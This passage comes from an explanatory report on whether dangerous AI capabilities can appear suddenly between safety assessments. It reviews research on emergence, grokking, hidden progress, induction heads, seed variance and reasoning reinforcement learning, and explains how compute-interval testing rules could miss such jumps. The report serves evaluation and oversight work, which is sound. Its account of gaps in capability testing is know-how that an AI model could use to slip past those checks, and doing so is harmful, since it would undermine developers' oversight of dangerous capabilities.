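Suppose a model misunderstands 10% of text pieces, and a model ten times larger misunderstands 5%. If we join the pieces in pairs, the larger model makes a mistake in at most 10% of the pairs. Arora and Goyal can therefore guarantee that it performs as well on pairs of skills as the smaller model did on single skills, and that another tenfold increase gives the same performance on sets of four. With 10,000 skills there are about 400 trillion sets of four, so a model that handles even a tenth of them must have learned to combine skills in ways it never saw in training.

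A tenfold increase in both parameters and text takes about a hundred times the compute. That is a little over three fourfold intervals, or about two years at the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's hypothetical example. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence". The slow pace is fairly reassuring for a tester, but the results are lower bounds, so models may improve faster. The results also apply to most combinations of skills, not all, so a dangerous one could be an exception. If text falls into specialised areas such as science or finance, the theory can't predict how fast a model improves in each.

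#### When a task needs every part

The rise is steeper if a model can't do a task at all until it has learned every skill the task requires. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained small image generators to draw circles and triangles in two sizes and two colours, but left some combinations, such as small blue triangles, out of the training data. The model learned shape and size early but kept drawing these triangles in red, the most common colour in its training data. The researchers scored each drawing by multiplying the accuracies for shape, size and colour, so the score stayed low until the model learned to change the colour, and then rose suddenly. Adding the accuracies instead suggested steady progress.

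They describe this with a simple formula. Suppose an ability has *n* parts, and at each training step the model has a chance *p* of learning each part that it still lacks. If it learns the parts independently and never forgets them, the probability that it has all of them after *t* steps is:

*P* = (1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.1, the formula gives these results:

| Parts | Steps until *P* = 10% | Steps until *P* = 50% | Steps until *P* = 90% |
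|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 22 |
| 10 | 15 | 26 | 43 |
| 100 | 36 | 47 | 65 |

The rise from 10% to 90% takes about as many steps for 100 parts as for 10, but it starts later, so it is much steeper relative to the training already done. During the rise, the total number of training steps grows 22-fold for an ability with one part, about threefold for ten parts and less than twofold for a hundred. If model growth worked the same way, a tester who assessed models only after each fourfold increase in compute could miss the entire rise of a ten-part ability. In the table, going from 10 parts to 100 also delays the halfway point only from step 26 to step 47. Once a model has learned many basic abilities, it could therefore gain complicated combinations of them in quick succession.

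Okawa and colleagues measured progress over training steps, so applying the formula to larger models is a guess. They suspect that the same multiplication partly explains why abilities emerge with scale, but they caution against transferring their results directly to large models. On photographs of faces, the model mostly learned combinations in the predicted order, but learned one too early.

They also varied how many examples of each kind the training data contained. The model learned to change colour after about ten relevant examples, but learned to change shape only above a higher threshold. They suggest that a developer could prevent a harmful skill by removing enough of the relevant data, even if some remains. But if the threshold is a number of examples, as Michaud and colleagues assume, a developer that filters out 90% of the relevant examples will reach the threshold again with a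 dataset ten times as large.

### Learned relations that connect

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) attributes sudden gains to links between the things a model has learned. Percolation theory describes how random links join scattered points into one large cluster. Suppose a model has read about a man walking, a man being stoic and a lawyer walking. Walking links lawyers to men, and men are linked to stoicism, so the model could infer that a lawyer can be stoic without having read it.

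With few links, most points belong to tiny clusters and such inferences rarely work. If there are *E* entities (such as man and lawyer) and *K* properties (such as walking), a large cluster begins to form once the number of random links reaches about:

√(*E* × *K*)

The experiment used an invented language in which each class of entities had 90 members and 1,800 possible properties. Under the formula, the critical point is about 400 links, or 0.25% of the 162,000 possible entity-property pairs.

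This transition is continuous. Just past the critical point, the large cluster is still small and grows in proportion to the number of links beyond that point, but this growth is fast. In the simplest case, with equal numbers of entities and properties, the cluster contains about 18% of the entities and properties at 1.1 times the critical number of links, 80% at twice that number and 98% at four times. A tester who checked just before the critical point and again at twice the critical number of links would see a very large gain, even though the growth is continuous.

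#### The test in an invented language

The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on sentences from their invented language. The language had a strict grammar and rules about which properties could go with which entities. The network learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, its accuracy on the rules for matching verbs with subjects and objects rose from almost zero to perfect. Much later, it began to learn which descriptions fitted which entities, and its accuracy reached 30–35%, compared with the 20% at most it could have reached by memorizing the pairs it had seen. Its performance on other tasks, such as unscrambling sentences, rose shortly after it learned the rules those tasks depended on.

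To test the formula, the researchers changed the number of descriptive properties. If the theory is right, quadrupling the number should double the training needed to reach the transition. It did when they measured how well the network followed the rules for descriptions, but unscrambling sentences with descriptions took about eight times as much training. The relationship changed again when they doubled the number of entities, and they have no explanation for either result. The theory therefore predicted the change in timing for the rules, but not for the unscrambling task, which is what a tester would have been watching. The experiment increased the amount of training data rather than comparing networks of different sizes.

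Lubana and colleagues recommend measuring the underlying structure directly and using it to predict when another training run will improve. They knew the structure of their language because they had designed it. A developer would first have to work out what structure a dangerous capability depends on.

### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

The threshold in the experiments by Du and colleagues, a pre-training loss of about 2.2 for two exams and two sets of word problems, describes when abilities appear but doesn't explain why. If ability depends on loss, model size is a poor warning sign, because a developer can reach the same loss with a small model and more text. With the scaling law that Arora and Goyal use, a model with 10 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens of text reaches a loss of 2.2, and so does one with 1 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. (Losses under that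 law are not comparable with those in the experiments.)

Loss thresholds fit the quantization model well, because if models learn skills in a fixed order, each skill appears at a particular average loss. But four unrelated skills would probably appear at four different losses. A shared threshold looks more like what happened with the invented language, where several tasks improved after the network learned a structure they all needed. Du and colleagues suspect that difficulty matters. RACE, a reading test in much the same format as the exams, includes the article the model needs, and scores on it improved from the start.

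Data from training Meta's LLaMA models, which have between 7 and 65 billion parameters, support the general link between loss and performance. On six tasks, models of different sizes mostly followed the same curve of performance against loss. But Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, report that the link can break down completely when the test material differs from the training material. Dangerous tasks may well differ in this way, especially if a developer has filtered the training text.

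### Evidence from larger models

Researchers have rarely tested these theories on large language models. Michaud and colleagues' analysis covered models with up to 6.4 billion parameters, and the largest model that Du and colleagues trained had 32 billion. The experiments on composition and percolation used small networks and artificial data. None of these studies tested a dangerous capability.

Some newer work supports parts of the theories. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a study of language-model checkpoints in which models learned component tasks before the tasks that combined them, as the composition theories predict. It also cites a study that measured a language model's loss separately for different groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average loss had hidden. Neither finding shows how much a finished model gains over its predecessor.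 *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still presents percolation as a solvable model, useful for showing how regularities in data can create critical thresholds.

Berti and colleagues describe another way a score can stay flat and then rise. As models grow, their scores can fall and then rise on questions of one difficulty, while rising and then falling on questions of another. These trends can cancel out, so the overall score stays flat even though the models are changing. Testers could detect this by reporting scores for easy and hard questions separately. Berti and colleagues also note that for most of the 137 emergent abilities in one catalogue, nobody has checked whether an internal mechanism explains the behaviour.

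### One skill, an average or all skills at once

The theories imply different warnings for a dangerous capability, depending on how it draws on the model's skills. Suppose testers assess a model each time its number of skills doubles, which by the earlier calculation takes roughly four times the compute. Suppose also that a capability draws on ten skills, and the model learns two of them between assessments. The table shows the score if the task needs only the sixth skill, if the score averages all ten, and if the task needs all ten.

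| Skills the model has | Task needs one skill | Average over ten skills | Task needs all ten skills |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 400 | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| 800 | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| 1,600 | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| 3,200 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Real scores would be less tidy, because models usually apply a skill with less than 100% reliability. The last column would then rise steeply over a few assessments, for the same reason that exact-match scores do. Scores on a broad biology exam probably resemble the average, while scores on a network attack in which every stage has to work are closer to the last column. It is harder to say whether any dangerous capability depends on a single rare skill, although a capability will appear to if the model has already learned every other skill required.

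A tester can recognise an average in advance because its score is already rising. The other two both score zero at every assessment before they appear, but testing the parts can distinguish them. At 1,600 skills, the capability in the last column still scores zero, but separate tests would show that the model has eight of its ten parts. Testers can do this only if they know what the parts are. The tests also don't reveal how rare the missing parts are, so the capability could be complete at the next assessment or several later.

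A capability that rests on one indivisible skill gives the least warning, because it has no parts to test separately. The developer could estimate how often the skill appears in the training text, though this method is untested as a way to predict capabilities. The developer could also use the fine-tuning method of Snell and colleagues, which predicted capabilities at most about one fourfold increase in training compute ahead. If skills develop gradually and in parallel, repeated sampling might reveal a few successes sooner.

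If a task needs ten parts and a model has nine, a user might supply the last one or connect the model to a software tool that does. The model could therefore gain the whole capability between two assessments without any change to its weights.

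## Sudden learning during a training run

The experiments on composition and percolation followed single networks as they trained. Training changes a network's weights in many small steps, each slightly reducing its errors on a batch of examples. A skill can appear within a few of these steps without causing any jump between finished models. Suppose every model suddenly learns to add after 5% of its training. An assessor who tests only finished models will find that they can all add. Training length can also make a skill seem to depend on size. If a small model needs 120,000 steps to learn something, a larger one needs 80,000, and the developer stops both at 100,000, only the larger one will have learned it.

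### Why learning can stall and then speed up

Even a very simple network can learn this way. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, analysed networks that only multiply and add. Take a network with two layers of weights and one feature, meaning a pattern that links inputs to outputs. Let *s* be the strength of the pattern in the data, *a* the feature's weight in the first layer and *b* its weight in the second. The network's estimate of the pattern is the product *u* = *a* × *b*. If training always changes the weights in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest, then

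*τ* d*a*/d*t* = *b*(*s* − *ab*)

*τ* d*b*/d*t* = *a*(*s* − *ab*)

where a larger *τ* means slower learning. Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so when both are tiny, neither can grow quickly. If they start out equal, their product follows

*τ* d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*)

Growth is slow while *u* is near zero, fast in the middle, and slow again as *u* approaches *s*. Starting from *u*₀, the time needed to reach a fraction *f* of the full strength is

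*t* = (*τ* / 2*s*) × ln[*f*(*s* − *u*₀) / ((1 − *f*)*u*₀)]

| Feature strength *s* | Starting value *u*₀ | Time to reach 10% | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.4*τ* | 2.2*τ* |
| 1 | 0.000001 | 5.8*τ* | 2.2*τ* |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 10.9*τ* | 4.4*τ* |
| 0.1 | 0.000001 | 46.6*τ* | 22.0*τ* |

A smaller starting value lengthens the plateau but not the rise, so the rise looks more sudden relative to the training before it. A weaker feature lengthens both the plateau and the rise.

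The network is learning throughout the plateau. In the second row, *u* has grown ten-thousandfold by 4.6*τ*, but the squared error has fallen by only 2%. Someone who could measure *u* would see steady exponential growth that barely shows in the error.

Saxe and colleagues found that the formula roughly matched simulated linear networks with small random starting weights, and also a nonlinear network on the same task. They warned that the match with nonlinear networks probably depends on the problem.

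### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported the best-known case of sudden learning during training in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer, with about 400,000 parameters, on arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. With 97 numbers, for example, 90 plus 10 gives 3. In one experiment, the network trained on half of all possible division problems and had to answer the rest.

The model got nearly all the training problems right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of learning on new problems until about 100,000 steps, and it took nearly a million steps to become almost perfect on them. The researchers called this late, sudden success on new problems grokking.

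Exact-match scoring doesn't explain the plateau, because the loss on new problems, a continuous measure, got worse from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it began to improve. The researchers left out weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller weights, to show how late learning can start. On another task, when the network trained on 25–30% of the problems, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median time to success by 40–50%. With much more data, performance on the training problems and performance on the new ones improved closer together in time.

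In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic-like tasks. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers can do both by controlling the overall size of the starting weights. Grokking is therefore not limited to arithmetic, but it depends on the training setup.

### Hidden progress

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a network was doing during the plateau. They trained a one-layer transformer to do addition modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

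The finished network turned each number into a rotation around a circle, combined the two rotations and read off the sum. It did this at five rotation speeds, which the researchers call key frequencies. They then returned to earlier versions of the network and calculated two quantities:

- The restricted loss is the network's loss when they kept only the key frequencies in its output.
- The excluded loss is its loss on the training data when they removed only those frequencies.

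For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorized its training data. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose, so the network was increasingly relying on rotations. Its ordinary loss stayed flat on both training pairs and new pairs. After epoch 9,400, weight decay removed the memorized answers, and the loss on new pairs suddenly fell. The network had built its general method well before its test results improved.

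This is an example of hidden progress, a gradual change inside a network that its loss and accuracy don't reveal. A useful measure of hidden progress would also predict how much training remains before the visible change, but Nanda and colleagues said they had no general way to predict this timing. They also needed the finished network to identify the five frequencies, so nobody could have calculated their two measures during the plateau. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

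### Sparse parity

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied the odd-or-even task that Michaud and colleagues later used for their subtasks, in which only a few bits of a random string matter. A guess based on only some of those bits is no better than chance. If three of 50 bits matter, there are 19,600 possible sets of three, and finding two of the right bits doesn't improve the guess.

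Many kinds of network learned the task, usually with a long plateau in error followed by a rapid fall. Two results suggest that the networks were not searching at random for the right bits. Random search would sometimes succeed early by luck, but none of a million runs did. Runs with the same starting weights also took similar amounts of time, even when they saw different random examples.

Their analysis suggests that progress builds up slowly instead. Training changes the weights for the relevant bits slightly differently from the others, and these small differences add up. For an idealized network with at least three relevant bits, the researchers proved that the error stays above 49% for almost all of the training time, and that this share of the time approaches 100% as the string gets longer.

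They also plotted the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This measure showed gradual progress during the plateau, and looked different when the network trained on pure noise. Unlike the restricted and excluded losses, researchers can calculate it without knowing the answer. But they chose it because their theory of this task suggested it would work. In a model that is learning thousands of skills at once, large changes in the weights wouldn't tell an assessor which skill was about to appear.

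### Early warnings that don't need the answer

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, tested a measure that requires no theory of the task. Xu updated the network on one random batch of training data and then another, repeated the updates in the opposite order from the same starting weights, and measured how far apart the resulting weights were. This distance tends to rise when the order of the updates matters more.

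Xu trained networks with between 150,000 and 1.5 million parameters on two tasks: turning commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. On the command task, 12 of 13 runs grokked, and the warning came before grokking in 11 of them. On the bracket task, 15 of 16 runs grokked, and the warning came before grokking in at least 14. Suppressing certain parts of the weight updates delayed or prevented grokking, which is some evidence that the measure is related to the cause of grokking.

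The warning was much less informative about timing. In three bracket runs with different learning rates, it came at step 1,000 each time, but the networks grokked at steps 1,200, 10,800 and 44,000. False alarms are also possible. In Xu's earlier arithmetic experiments, the measure grew 30- to 50-fold even in networks that never grokked. That growth would meet Xu's requirement of a tenfold rise for a warning, but not necessarily the requirement of a minimum absolute level.

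Researchers have found signals that come before a transition and don't depend on knowing the solution, but they tested these signals on small tasks where they already expected grokking. An assessor of a large model would need to know which skill was developing and roughly when it would become usable, and none of the signals shows both.

### Induction heads in language models

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found a sudden change in transformers trained on ordinary text. An attention head is a part of a transformer that looks back at earlier tokens. An induction head is one that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow again. If "Mrs" was followed by "Dursley" earlier in a story, the head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs".

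Researchers at Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, by comparing the loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed in the same period.

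For small models, there is good evidence that induction heads caused the improvement. When the researchers removed the heads, in-context learning fell sharply. When they changed the architecture so that a one-layer model could form induction heads, that model also developed in-context learning. For large models, they had only correlations, based on 15 checkpoints per model.

In this case, the transition was abrupt over training steps but not over scale. It took one doubling of training text, so it could fall between two tests spaced at fourfold increases in compute. But in the large models it came only 1–2% of the way through training, and afterwards models of many sizes had about the same in-context learning score, so someone comparing finished models would have seen no jump.

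The change was broad enough to cause a visible bump in the training loss. Olsson and colleagues note that a narrower skill such as arithmetic would barely affect the loss.

Later researchers have made some progress in explaining the timing. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that in a simplified task, the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the input's length, so doubling the length would make the wait about four times as long. They could find this rule because they were studying a mechanism that others had already identified.

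### Training runs that differ only by chance

Two training runs with the same data and settings can end differently if their random seeds differ. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports addition experiments that used 200 seeds for each size of network. The researchers trained the networks on sums with up to 35 digits and tested them on sums with 40. The runs split into a successful group and an unsuccessful one.

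As the networks grew, the share of successful runs and the average score usually rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high. If someone trained only one network of each size, the results could look smooth or abrupt depending on the seeds. Success did become possible suddenly, at a minimum size of three layers or two attention heads per layer in these experiments, but networks had to be larger before most runs succeeded.

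Because the researchers couldn't afford to train large language models from scratch dozens of times, they took two small models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then continued training on mixtures of news and questions from the MMLU exam, using 80 random replacements for each mixture. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most versions of the smaller model scored near zero. At 10%, the versions split into one group near zero and another at 25% (the score for guessing) or above. Above 20%, all of them scored around 25% or higher.

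Much of this difference came from learning to give an answer in the required format, so it is weak evidence that knowledge of the subjects appears suddenly. The split remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. But the loss on the training text varied smoothly between runs, so a developer couldn't have relied on it to tell which runs had learned to answer the exam.

The researchers also trained small transformers from scratch to turn English statements into questions. The training examples were consistent with both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler, wrong one. Most six-layer networks learned the correct rule and scored 100% on new sentences that distinguished the two rules, but some learned the wrong one and scored 0%.

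### What an assessor can learn from one run

A developer usually has only one full training run of each large model to test. Suppose 30% of possible runs at one size acquire a dangerous skill and score 90%, while the others score 10%. At the next size, 60% acquire it. The average score rises from 34% to 58%, but each individual model still scores either 10% or 90%.

With one training run at each model size, an assessor has a 42% chance of seeing an 80-point gain, a 12% chance of seeing an 80-point loss, and a 46% chance of seeing no change. The assessor could mistake a lucky run for a sudden effect of scale, or an unlucky one for evidence that the larger model is safe. Repeating the test would measure each model's ability more precisely, but it wouldn't show how other training runs would have turned out.

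A negative result therefore applies only to the model tested. A developer that trains the model again from scratch should repeat the assessment, even if the data, size and compute are the same. A developer could also train many small models to estimate how often they acquire the skill. If 10% of runs at some small size succeed, a single run would probably miss the skill, but 20 runs would have an 88% chance of including at least one success. This would be most useful for skills that small models can learn.

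Testing saved checkpoints can show whether a skill is already developing within the one large run. But the grokking experiments show that learning can continue while a score stays flat. In the network that learned to add, loss on new pairs fell from about epoch 9,400 to 14,000, an increase of only 50% in training. If tests had been run at every fourfold increase in training, one could easily have come before the drop and the next after it.

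### How far the small experiments apply

The same mechanism could plausibly operate in much larger models, which also have many layers whose weights depend on one another. The induction-head results show that transformers trained on ordinary text can change abruptly. *From Approximation to Emergence* also describes language models that learned simpler correlations first and then suddenly acquired an attention pattern that follows grammar.

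Grokking is a weaker guide to frontier models because its long delay depends on a network memorizing a limited dataset before it learns a general rule. Power and colleagues found that the delay shrinks with more data. Nanda and colleagues found that, with enough data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, but both still fell sharply after a period of training. Learning may therefore still be sudden even when more data removes the delay.

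The small networks also learned one task each, often with a single mechanism. A frontier model learns many skills that can support or compete with one another, so the small experiments can't show whether a dangerous capability that draws on several skills would appear gradually or suddenly. The networks learned to predict answers already in the data, so the experiments are weak evidence about reinforcement learning, where grokking may take a different form.

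These results are a good reason to test checkpoints and not to treat a plateau as proof of inability. To estimate how often dangerous capabilities will jump in frontier models, or by how much, researchers would instead need repeated measurements of those capabilities throughout large training runs, preferably with several seeds.

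## Reinforcement learning for reasoning as a step change

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a similar model, DeepSeek-R1, and described its training method. Both companies used reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards a model when its chain of reasoning ends in a correct answer. These were among the leading models of their day, unlike the small networks that grokked arithmetic, so they are a better guide to whether frontier capabilities can jump.

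### How the training works

A developer starts with a base model, which it has trained only to predict text. This stage is called pre-training. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes what the company did next to produce R1-Zero, the simplest version of its model:

1. The model receives a question with a checkable answer, such as a mathematical problem, and writes 16 answers, each with its own reasoning.
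2. A program marks each answer by comparing it with the known solution or, for code, by running tests.
3. The program gives each answer an "advantage", which is its reward minus the average reward of the 16, divided by their standard deviation.
4. The training algorithm changes the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.
5. The process repeats with new questions.

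Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and each earns a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, without showing it how to reason. Over 10,400 training steps of 512 answers each, its responses became longer and began to include checks and alternative approaches. Its accuracy on a single attempt at AIME 2024, a contest for strong school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Part of this rise came suddenly at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer. Tests run shortly before and after that step would have shown a marked gain from very little extra training.

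R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 on a few thousand worked examples before the reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned the model on roughly 800,000 samples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), and ran a second round of reinforcement learning.

OpenAI has published much less about how it trained o1, but its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1's scores with those of GPT-4o, an earlier model without this training.

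| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| Codeforces programming contests, percentile among humans | 11 | 62 | 89 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| MMLU exam | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

The gains were largest in mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers. MMLU had little room left for improvement. ARC Prize, which runs the abstract puzzle test ARC-AGI, found only modest scores on it.

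### Why a compute interval would miss it

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning used little compute compared with pre-training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put it at 100,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, or 3.75% of the pre-training compute. At 3.75% per run, DeepSeek could have repeated the training 80 times before its total compute reached four times the pre-training amount. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations in total, 18% more than the 3.4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base. A rule requiring a test at every fourfold increase in training compute would not have required one for R1.

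OpenAI's announcement gives no compute totals for o1. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3, a successor released in April 2025, as on o1. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that o3's reinforcement learning used about 10% as much compute as its pre-training. If both figures are right, the share for o1 was 1% or less.

Reinforcement learning later came to use more compute relative to pretraining. Epoch AI assumes that Grok 4, which the American developer xAI released in July 2025, used between 10% and 100% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. If a developer raises this ratio from 1% to 100% while keeping pretraining the same, its reinforcement learning compute grows a hundredfold but its total compute slightly less than doubles, so a rule based on total compute would still miss most of that growth.

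Capability also came to depend on the compute used to run a model, as well as the compute used to train it. With one answer per problem, o1 solved 74% of AIME problems. It solved 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 answers. In an international programming contest, a version of o1 with extra training scored 213 points when allowed 50 submissions per problem. When allowed 10,000, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. The weights were the same in each comparison, so no rule that bases retesting on training would have required a new test between the lower score and the higher one.

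Testers therefore have to set a limit on a model's computation before they can say what it can do. *OpenAI o1*, a collection of material on the release, quotes the finding that METR "could not confidently upper-bound the capabilities" of the models while it had access to them.

### One jump, a steeper trend or both

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI scores GPT-4o at 129.1 in August 2024, o1-preview at 135.8 in September and the full version of o1 at 142.7 in December, a gain of 13.6 points for OpenAI's models in a little over four months. Among models without reasoning training, the best score rose by about 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025, which would have added only about 2 points in that time. By AI Impacts' method for measuring discontinuities, o1 was nearly two years ahead of that trend.

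The gain came in two steps of almost equal size, o1-preview and then o1, and the first was not clearly outside the normal range. Epoch AI uses the scatter of earlier and later scores to calculate a 90% range for what the next model without reasoning training would have scored. The top of this range was about 137.7 in mid-September 2024, above o1-preview's score, and about 139.2 by mid-December, well below o1's. A developer with only the September result could reasonably have called o1-preview a good model on the old trend.

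The rate of improvement also changed. From o1-preview onwards, the best score rose fairly steadily by about 14 points a year, and in Epoch AI's data up to 1 September 2026 no model after o1 beat the previous record by more than 3.2 points. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds the same pattern on three of four measures. These were best described by a separate straight line for each kind of model, with a one-off jump for reasoning models and then growth two to three times as fast. However, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted some of the measures about as well, so the exact shape of the trend is uncertain.

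#### The date of the break

Epoch AI estimated in an earlier analysis that progress has been about 90% faster since April 2024, a figure that is widely repeated. Epoch fitted two connected straight lines to the best ECI scores and found growth of 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. The true speed-up could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

April 2024 is five months before o1-preview, and the 90% interval for the break ends on 19 August, also before its release. The method may explain the early date. It fits two lines that have to meet, so it can't show a jump, and the steeper line has to start early enough to reach the higher scores. If we extend Epoch AI's later line for reasoning models backwards, it crosses the line for the other models in about February 2024, when nobody had released a reasoning model. We would therefore expect the method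 to give an early date if scores jumped in September 2024 and then grew faster.

But progress may also have sped up for reasons other than reasoning training. The top score among models without reasoning training rose 3.8 points between March 2023 and June 2024, or 3 points a year. It then rose another 7.6 points by February 2025, or 11 points a year. Reasoning training can't directly explain this faster growth. Developers may have improved their pre-training or trained ordinary models on the output of reasoning models.

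#### METR's time horizons

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model can complete half the time. It originally found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. Epoch AI looked for a break in the older series and found that growth sped up by 40% in October 2024.

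These figures fit a steeper trend better than a jump at o1-preview. On METR's older set of tasks, o1-preview had a horizon of 22 minutes, compared with 19 for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released three months earlier. The next version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training, reached 30 minutes in October. The full o1 then reached 39 and o3 reached 91. The estimates are rough, with confidence intervals of 12 to 41 minutes for o1-preview and 18 to 84 for o1.

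METR's estimates for recent models are even less certain. The 89-day figure predates a March 2026 correction to METR's method, which lowered some recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and a warning from METR in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

#### Other explanations

Epoch AI cautions that, within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, models wrote out more reasoning, and developers allowed more computation per answer. Because these changes usually come together, a trend in benchmark scores can't show how much each contributed. The fourth measure, based on an unusual set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, shows no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But Epoch AI had only a year of earlier data, so it could easily have missed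 a break in the trend.

The scale itself is another possible cause. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, argues that the distance between two ECI scores depends on modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ scores. Ten points near the top may not represent the same improvement as ten points further down. This is a good reason to distrust a change of slope. It matters less for the jump, because a stretched scale would affect reasoning models and other models with similar scores alike, and in late 2024 the reasoning models scored higher.

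The evidence for both a jump and a steeper trend is therefore strongest in mathematics and programming. It is much less clear how far either extends to tasks without automatic marking.

### Converting the gain into compute

A developer whose rules are based on compute can still account for a new method by converting the improvement into compute. Davidson and colleagues (2023) proposed a measure for this, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply its training compute to get the same improvement without the new method.

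If multiplying compute by *F* adds *d* points to a score, then an improvement of *D* points is worth:

compute-equivalent gain = *F*^(*D*/*d*)

DeepSeek-V3 and R1 make a good example because they share a base model. Epoch AI scores them at 133.1 and 139.7, so *D* is 6.6 points. We can estimate *F* and *d* from Meta's Llama 3.1 family. The largest model has 405 billion parameters and scores 129.0, while the next largest has 70 billion and scores 125.5, so *d* is 3.5 points. If Meta trained both on the same amount of text, the larger one used 5.8 times the compute, which gives *F*. The gain from V3 to R1 is then worth 5.8^(6.6/3.5), or about 28 times the compute.

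The answer depends heavily on which models are compared. If the comparison starts instead from the smallest Llama 3.1 model, which has 8 billion parameters and scores 115.4, compute rises 51-fold for 13.6 points. At that rate, R1's gain is equivalent to only about a sevenfold increase in compute. The ECI scores are also uncertain, and at the extremes of their 90% intervals, R1's gain could be under 2 points or over 12.

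Still, even a sevenfold gain in effective compute exceeds the fourfold interval between tests and the sixfold margin in Anthropic's first policy, and DeepSeek achieved it with at most 18% more actual compute. Those early rules counted effective compute, so in principle they would have required a test. But a developer can calculate the gain in effective compute only after testing the new model. Before that, it would have to forecast how well an untried method will work.

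The conversion also depends on what a tester measures. On METR's older tasks, R1's horizon was 27 minutes and DeepSeek-V3's was 18. At the original doubling time, this difference equals less than four months of progress, whereas the same pair's ECI gain equals about a year of progress at the rate of models without reasoning training. There is no reason to think the figure for a dangerous capability would match either. Part of R1's gain also comes from spending more computation on each answer, which the formula includes in the gain from training.

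### The case for continuity

People who expect capabilities to grow smoothly can cite OpenAI's announcement of o1, which graphs the model's accuracy on AIME against training compute and against the compute used to answer. In both graphs, accuracy rises smoothly with compute plotted on a logarithmic axis. A developer that tested the model during training, instead of comparing GPT-4o with the finished o1, might have seen the ability develop gradually.

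Khatri and colleagues provide much more detailed evidence, from experiments that used over 400,000 GPU-hours. They describe the pass rate *R* after an amount *C* of reinforcement learning as

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid / *C*)^*B*)

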